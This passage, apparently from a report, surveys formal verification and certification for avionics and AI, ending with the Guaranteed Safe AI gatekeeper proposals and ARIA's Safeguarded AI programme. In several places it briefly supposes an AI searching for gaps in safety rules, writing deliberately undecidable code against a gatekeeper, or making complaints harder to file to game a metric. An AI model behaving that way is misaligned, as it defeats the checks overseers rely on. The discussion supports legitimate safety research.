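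Tests on the real computer are still needed because the proof relies on a model of it. They can detect a driver that reads the sensor's bytes in the wrong order, an interrupt that delays the calculation past the end of its cycle, or a program that runs out of memory.

### Qualifying the verification tool

If a prover wrongly accepts faulty code and nobody runs the tests it replaced, the fault may reach the aircraft. DO-330, the companion standard for tools, applies when a tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. It has five qualification levels, and the strictest, TQL-1, is for tools, such as code generators, that could insert an error into Level A software.

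A prover can miss an error but can't introduce one, so it usually falls under TQL-5, the lightest tool qualification level. Its users must specify what they need from it and show that it meets those needs in their setting, but they don't need evidence of how its developers built it. If they also use its results to skip another step, the tool needs TQL-4 for software at Levels A and B.

These demands are modest, given the soundness bugs that testers keep finding in SMT solvers. Certificates offer a stronger safeguard. If a qualified checker verifies every certificate, there is a good case that the solver itself needs no qualification. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) similarly reasons that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if its users fully and independently verify its output. An AI prover seems to meet this condition if a qualified kernel checks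 all its proofs, though no authority appears to have published a decision on such a prover.

### Proofs at Airbus

Airbus used proofs before DO-333 existed. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (2009), by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, describes how Airbus replaced unit tests, which each check one small piece of code, with proofs for part of the A380's most critical software.

Airbus also applied Astrée, an abstract-interpretation tool from the École normale supérieure in Paris, to the A340's primary flight-control software. According to its developers, in November 2003 Astrée proved that the program's 132,000 lines of C contain no run-time errors, such as division by zero or arithmetic overflow. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC and raised no false alarms. The proof covers every input within the stated assumptions, which no set of tests could do, but it doesn't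 show that the program commands the right movements.

Moy, Ledinot and colleagues (2013) call formal verification a cost-effective alternative to testing at Airbus and Dassault Aviation. They base this judgement on experience rather than a controlled comparison, and two of the five authors worked for those companies.

Railway standards encourage proof more strongly. EN 50128, the European standard for railway control software, ranks software by safety integrity level (SIL) from 0 to 4. Its 2011 edition "highly recommends" formal methods at SIL 3 and 4, and engineers must justify leaving out a highly recommended technique. Paris's line 14 is the best-known example of formal methods in railway software. EN 50128 also advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at any level above 0. Its successor, EN 50716 (2023), merges it with the standard for software on board trains.

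### Why learned components do not fit

All of this assumes that people write requirements and then write code to meet them. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that a neural network's behaviour comes from training data, and that engineers cannot trace a single weight to a requirement as they can a line of code.

Structural coverage also stops being useful, since a single test can reach 100 percent. The program that runs a network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the same function to every neuron. Processing one image executes every line, and usually turns some neurons on and leaves others off. A network with random weights would get the same coverage as a trained one, because the two differ only in their weights.

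Mavridou and colleagues point out that the conventional software around a network still has to meet DO-178C. For the network itself, EASA's concept paper Issue 02 (March 2024) proposes "learning assurance", which means checking the data and the training process as strictly as engineers now check requirements and code.

One of its replacements for structural coverage is to test the network on every pair of operating conditions. If five conditions, such as sun angle and cloud cover, can each take four values, there are 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests cover every pair of values for any two conditions. These tests could catch a network that fails only at certain combinations of sun angle and background light, like the landing network in *Refining Perception Contracts*, but could miss one that fails only when three conditions coincide.

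EASA also wants a bound on how much worse the network may perform in operation than in training. The concept paper gives a classical formula:

gap < √((d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n).

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that this type of network can label in every possible way. If d is 13,000, the number of parameters in an ACAS Xu network (the true d may well be higher), limiting the gap to one percentage point requires about 1.6 billion training examples. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks and allows bounds from a separate test set instead. By Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.001, about 35,000 independent test examples give the same margin, regardless of the network's size.

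### Which uses the authorities admit

As of late 2026, aviation authorities on both sides of the Atlantic are considering machine learning only for less critical functions. Issue 02 of EASA's guidance covers AI that assists people or acts under their oversight. Under it, EASA initially accepts networks trained on labelled data at Levels C and D, and systems trained without labels only at Level D. It does not accept systems that keep learning in service.

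The joint European and US standard ED-324/ARP6983 has similar limits. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only supervised learning completed before deployment, up to Level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE still lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December. A second edition is to add techniques such as reinforcement learning.

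The FAA starts from individual projects. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) keeps existing requirements unless they prove inadequate, and separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case, in which a small neural network from Collins Aerospace replaces a slower conventional algorithm for recommending cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose this function because it is only Level D, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance. Co-author Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account. The agreement is a real precedent, but for an easy case, since a pilot can ignore bad advice.

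Aviation engineers can normally give a component a lower assurance level if an independent component contains its failures, and ASTM F3269 describes such an arrangement for functions that are hard to assure. EASA does not yet allow this reduction for items within a machine-learning component. This appears to mean that the Level C limit still applies to a network with a verified monitor and a proven fallback, so the network cannot be used in a Level A function in Europe.

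These limits may loosen. EASA's proposed Issue 03 covers reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in August 2026. EASA has also proposed detailed rules in NPA 2025-07 to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add these rules to the regulations for each part of aviation. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Act's duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

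For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) extends the existing safety standards to AI. It covers data, training, testing and monitoring after release, and calls for manufacturers to argue that the resulting system is safe enough. It has no equivalent of aviation's Level C limit. A similar limit would exclude the neural networks that cars already depend on to detect pedestrians.

### What they ask of formal methods

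None of these documents requires a proof for approval. EASA calls formal methods "promising" for showing that a network is robust, but notes that in current research they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". That is a fair assessment for networks that take camera images, but it understates what verifiers can do for networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu proofs, for example, cover whole regions of flight.

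EASA is firmer about what happens after training. If engineers convert a network to another format or change its arithmetic so that it runs on an aircraft's computer, they must verify that the change preserves the network's important properties. Issue 02 says this is expected to need specific methods, such as formal ones. Formal methods suit this task because the trained network is an exact specification. A verifier can check whether the two versions ever differ by more than a set tolerance without needing a definition of what a pedestrian looks like.

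ED-324 will also cover formal methods, the subject of a video announced in EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025), but the committee's slides include no requirement to use them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over the finished network. The FAA wants requirements for the network itself, including its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. Verifiers can already bound this change in output for many networks.

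### Safety cases

No standard for self-driving cars has a record as long as DO-178C's, so a fixed list of objectives might leave out what matters most. The alternative is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its top claim might be that a car is safe enough to drive without a human in one city. Narrower claims support it, such as that the car always keeps room to stop, and each of these rests on further claims or on evidence. A proof of the braking rule and road tests of the brakes would support different claims.

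UL 4600, first published in April 2020, is a standard for safety arguments about autonomous products. It lists topics that the argument must address and requires an independent assessment, without prescribing a design or a pass mark. Developers can therefore use whatever evidence suits a new technology, but the assessor has to judge whether the argument holds, which is harder than checking that a document exists.

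In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) objects that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. One example is the safety case for a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the danger, and that its writers had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified".

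Independent challenge, the usual remedy, only helps if the assessor's job is to find faults. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had not checked the work properly. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes recording "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and keeping each one open until someone answers it. A defeater for the claim that pilots would quickly counter MCAS could have been that the sensor fault triggering MCAS also sets off several alarms.

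That claim passed conventional certification, so fixed objectives don't prevent confirmation bias either. UL 4600 requires developers to monitor measurable claims once the vehicles are in use, which adds a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the argument. If a developer claims in its safety case that a car brakes hard without cause at most once in 10,000 kilometres, and the fleet does so three times as often, the developer has to correct the car or the argument.

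## Proposals to prove general-purpose AI systems safe

A safety case for a driverless car can specify the roads, the speeds and most of the hazards. A general-purpose AI model may be used for tasks as different as writing software and answering medical questions, so its developers can't list its uses in advance, let alone the ways it might do harm. They rely mostly on tests, which can't cover every input.

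Some researchers want the developers of powerful systems to supply mathematical guarantees as well. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known framework for this. Its 17 authors include Wing, Seshia and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

### Three parts and their levels

The framework has the same components as Wing's E, M ⊨ P, on a much larger scale. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

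The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and the specification should reflect how much risk society accepts. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
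| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic with neural networks for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
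| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, also using internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same sampling, aimed at likely failures first |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
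| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The level numbers rank options only within a column. Strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above, which the braking car has, along with a Level 3 specification. For a general-purpose system, the world model and the specification are harder to supply than the verifier.

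### A gate that demands a proof

In this framework, the AI system cannot act on the world directly, because the verifier must approve every output. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, calls such a safeguard a gatekeeper and proposes using advanced AI to build it. For an electricity grid, the process might go like this:

1. **Model.** AI systems and grid engineers write a mathematical model of the power stations, lines and demand, and the engineers audit it.
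2. **Specification.** They set a limit, such as a one-in-a-million chance per day of overloading a line.
3. **Training.** Developers train a neural network to balance the grid, in a form that is easy to verify.
4. **Proof.** Another AI searches for a proof that the network stays within the limit. A small, formally verified program checks the proof.
5. **Operation.** The network controls the grid only if the proof passes. A monitor looks for signs that the model is wrong, and a backup controller stands ready to take over.

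As with a SAT solver's log, nobody has to trust the program that found the proof. A gatekeeper can also check individual outputs, such as a switching plan for the next hour, instead of the network that produced them. This is often easier, because the plan is short and the proof doesn't have to involve the network's weights. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest limiting approval to a fixed period, because a proof about one day is simpler than a proof about all future days.

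### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, argued in 2024 that physics, biology and society are too complex for strong guarantees. One of the framework's examples is an AI system that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. Dickson objects that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating trillions of cells over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a perfect simulator, somebody would have to measure the body's starting state in enough detail to run it.

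Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, replies that engineers don't model bridges atom by atom. They use physics and experiments to produce tables of material strength, then derive design rules with known limits and safety margins from those tables. A program could prove that a design follows those rules. In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), Omohundro reports that many people misunderstand how engineering models combine physics and experimental data. Dalrymple and colleagues add that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 percent per decade.

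The braking theorem already works as Omohundro describes. It needs only a measurable lower bound on braking, such as 5 m/s², not a model of the rubber in the tyres. But the designers who have used bridge rules wanted their bridges to stand, whereas an AI trying to make a bridge fall could search for a weakness that the rules don't mention. Omohundro's answer is to prove safety against every action available to a stated class of attackers, so somebody has to define that class correctly.

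Dickson's objection is convincing for claims about bodies, minds and societies, where nobody has a conservative bound like the one for brakes. It is weaker against narrower claims. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A synthesiser could enforce this by comparing each order with a list, without simulating a human body, though the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

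People's behaviour is also hard to represent in the world model. The framework's suggestion is to allow a set of possible behaviours and prove safety for all of them. For example, a power grid model might let every household draw anything from 0 to 10 kilowatts at any moment. This over-approximation may include so many unlikely combinations that no useful plan can be proved safe.

Jobst Heitzig, replying to Omohundro, asked what a "guarantee" about a model actually guarantees, since all models are wrong to some extent. Dalrymple and colleagues would include that uncertainty in the result. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

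(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A controller that acts twice a second takes 7,200 steps in an hour. If ε, the probability of an error at each step, is one in a million, the lower bound on the probability of an hour without an error is 99.3 percent. If ε is one in ten thousand, the bound falls to 49 percent. ε has to be estimated from observation. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million independent steps without an error, and an adversary may steer the system towards situations that those steps didn't include.

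Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is the weakest of their answers, because a safety proof requires a model that covers every way things could go wrong, whereas an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way.

### Has the difficulty only moved?

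Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used testing library Hypothesis, makes a different case against these proposals in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. A proof that treated the model's rounded arithmetic as exact would not apply to the model that runs.

A gatekeeper can avoid this problem by checking outputs instead of weights. But Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the framework moves the difficulty to the world model, because developers must then show that this model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

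The defense of the framework is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit so that regulators and outside critics can challenge them. This is an advantage if people can understand the model, but the assumptions in a learned simulator with a billion parameters would be as hard to inspect as those in the AI system it was supposed to check.

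Threat modelling and proof are also easier to combine than this dispute suggests. For example, analysts studying a hospital's power supply might identify two simultaneous switching requests as a threat, and a proof could then show that a lock prevents the problem. But Hatfield-Dodds is right that a proof is premature until analysts have worked out which threats matter.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that society can avoid the problem by using AI only to write verified tools. Explicit software won't match machine learning at everything, so people will still want learned systems. Somebody can also turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer, and a proof about the tool's individual answers wouldn't cover that loop. He still supports formal verification as one part of a portfolio, which is also how Dalrymple and colleagues present it.

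### Writing "no harm" as a formula

Suppose somebody tries to define harmlessness by comparing an action with doing nothing:

P(harm | action) ≤ P(harm | no action) + δ.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* mentions bounds of this kind as possible specifications. For a grid controller, "harm" could mean a blackout, and engineers could choose δ. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, harm is much harder to define, and the formula does not define it. A drug may lengthen one patient's life and shorten another's, or relieve pain while causing addiction. A system that withholds a cure also meets the limit, because its patients fare no worse than if it had done nothing.

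Nobody today seems able to write a general specification that rules out harm. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Forbidding advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A substitute that is easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it, since the system could make complaints harder to file.

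The choice of δ is also partly political, because it determines how much risk some people may impose on others. The framework therefore calls for collective deliberation about specifications. ARIA, the UK research agency behind the gatekeeper programme, has asked social scientists to study how to organise this deliberation.

Narrower properties would still be worth proving. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several:

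- Nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials.
- An AI chip works only in a permitted place, or only until a set date.
- A sensor erases its secret keys if someone tampers with it.
- A program translated from C into Rust behaves like the original.

AlphaProof Code's work on Signal suggests that software properties such as the last one can already be proved for some programs. Proving properties of the chip and the sensor is harder, because the physical device must match its mathematical description. Each of these properties would block a particular route to harm, such as a stolen chip or an intruder on a server, but proving all of them would not show that a general-purpose AI is safe.

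### What the impossibility theorems exclude

Other critics argue that proofs of AI safety are impossible in principle, but their theorems mostly concern a universal verifier, which must reach the right answer for every possible system. Rice's theorem, for example, rules out a verifier for all programs, yet engineers still verified the seL4 microkernel. A gatekeeper doesn't need to be universal because it can refuse anything it cannot prove safe, and engineers can design systems to make them easier to prove safe.

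Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies similar mathematics to a gatekeeper for AI-written code. One example is a program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unsettled, is true. By running programs, the gatekeeper will eventually catch every one that opens the safe, but no fixed set of rules with checkable evidence can clear every program that never does. Longer rulebooks don't remove the problem, because any sound rulebook of n bits fails to clear some harmless program of about n bits.

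The gatekeeper can refuse the Goldbach program. The program's author loses little, since the search works just as well without the command to open the safe. If programs can't create new commands while running, a checker can clear any program that doesn't contain that command. Pérez-Acle likewise proposes a checkable list that includes every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. If an AI deliberately writes undecidable code, the gatekeeper can therefore refuse it. His simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

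*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) rules out a universal verification procedure that is infallible, complete and tractable. It finds that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, but deciding it can take an extreme amount of computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites related results, including one that verification is NP-hard for simple neural networks, as evidence that alignment isn't solvable. However, worst-case hardness doesn't show that a particular system is hard to verify. Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet the best tools at VNN-COMP settle every ACAS Xu question.

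Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit that doesn't depend on computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a record x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Here x contains an input, the AI's output and the policy. Hasan's theorem is that, for large enough n, a fixed sound proof system cannot prove any statement of the form

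"x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n".

If such a proof existed, a program could search through all proofs until it found one and then print the x it mentions. Apart from a fixed part, this program only needs to contain the number n, and writing "one million" takes just 20 bits. So x would have a short description, which contradicts K(x) > n.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns both halves of the statement together, and Gregory Chaitin had shown in 1974 that the second half is unprovable by itself. Hasan's conclusion that some compliant outputs cannot be certified therefore doesn't follow. If the policy only requires a command to begin with 0, a checker that reads one digit can certify every compliant command, however long and random the rest is. Hasan himself recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which would fail if compliance were unprovable.

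One of two arguments combined in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) is that "semantic self-verification" is NP-complete even in simplified form. In semantic self-verification, a system checks its own behaviour against rules whose terms are open to interpretation. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025) infers that a system that responds quickly to complex rules cannot be completely verifying its behaviour against them. This inference is too strong, because many instances of NP-complete problems can be solved quickly. The paper treats the result as a reason to look for good approximations.

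Young also argues that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept like "harm" must be incomplete. The argument supports the doubts about the formula for harm, but it doesn't apply to a specification like "the level never exceeds 100 litres". Young proposes physically enforced limits that hold whatever the software does, and engineers could try to prove narrow properties of those limits too.

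These results don't rule out a safety proof for a system designed to be provable. They also don't show that such a system could do everything people want from a general-purpose AI. A gatekeeper that refused most useful requests would be safe, but few people would want to use it. Researchers can find out how much a gatekeeper would have to refuse only by building one.

### ARIA's £59 million programme

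ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set out to build one. It committed £59 million to the programme, as The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported at the launch. Dalrymple, its first director, organised the plan around three claims by sceptics that he hoped to overturn:

| Part | Sceptics' claim | Planned demonstration | What happened |
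|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Tools with which domain experts write models and specifications, and a proof checker | Expanded |
| Machine learning | A provably safe AI system wouldn't be competitive | A learned controller with proven bounds that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation | Cancelled in November 2025 |
| Applications | Nobody would use such a system | A working deployment in an industry such as energy or logistics | Second phase dropped in 2026 in favour of cybersecurity |

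Dalrymple also hoped the plan would persuade governments and companies that safe systems of this kind could be ready within 15 years and yield more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI. In his simplified game-theoretic model, it would then be rational for rivals to agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers.

ARIA had earmarked £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to do the machine-learning work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities the organisation was meant to develop would therefore probably emerge without it. He thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants. The agency stopped the selection shortly before applications closed and redirected the money to the tools.

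ARIA changed the applications part for a different reason. This part was meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than an open chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper on one service does little about a dangerous model that people can reach another way. ARIA therefore dropped the planned second phase for cyber-physical systems, such as energy networks, but let existing first-phase projects finish.

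Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She also said that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software and hardware. It starts with cybersecurity, where AI attacks make the need urgent, and keeps physical systems as a later goal. By November 2026, ARIA was asking teams, through its *Safeguarded AI* funding call, to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking the results.

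The first-phase projects have produced little public evidence about gatekeepers. A logistics team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. ARIA reports that the team is working with industrial partners but gives no proven safety bound or measured saving. It reports no results from the energy projects.

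ARIA's change of course was a decision about priorities, and the agency says its "conviction in the vision" is unchanged. It never ran the main tests of whether a provably safe controller could compete or whether a company would adopt one, so both questions remain open. Part of the strategy did fail, because gatekeepers were supposed to be ready before dangerous AI became widely available.

Cybersecurity is also an easier test than the original. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure. Its world model would mainly cover computers and network traffic, which engineers can describe far more exactly than patients or economies. A success would be useful, but it would not resolve Dickson's doubts about modelling the rest of the world.
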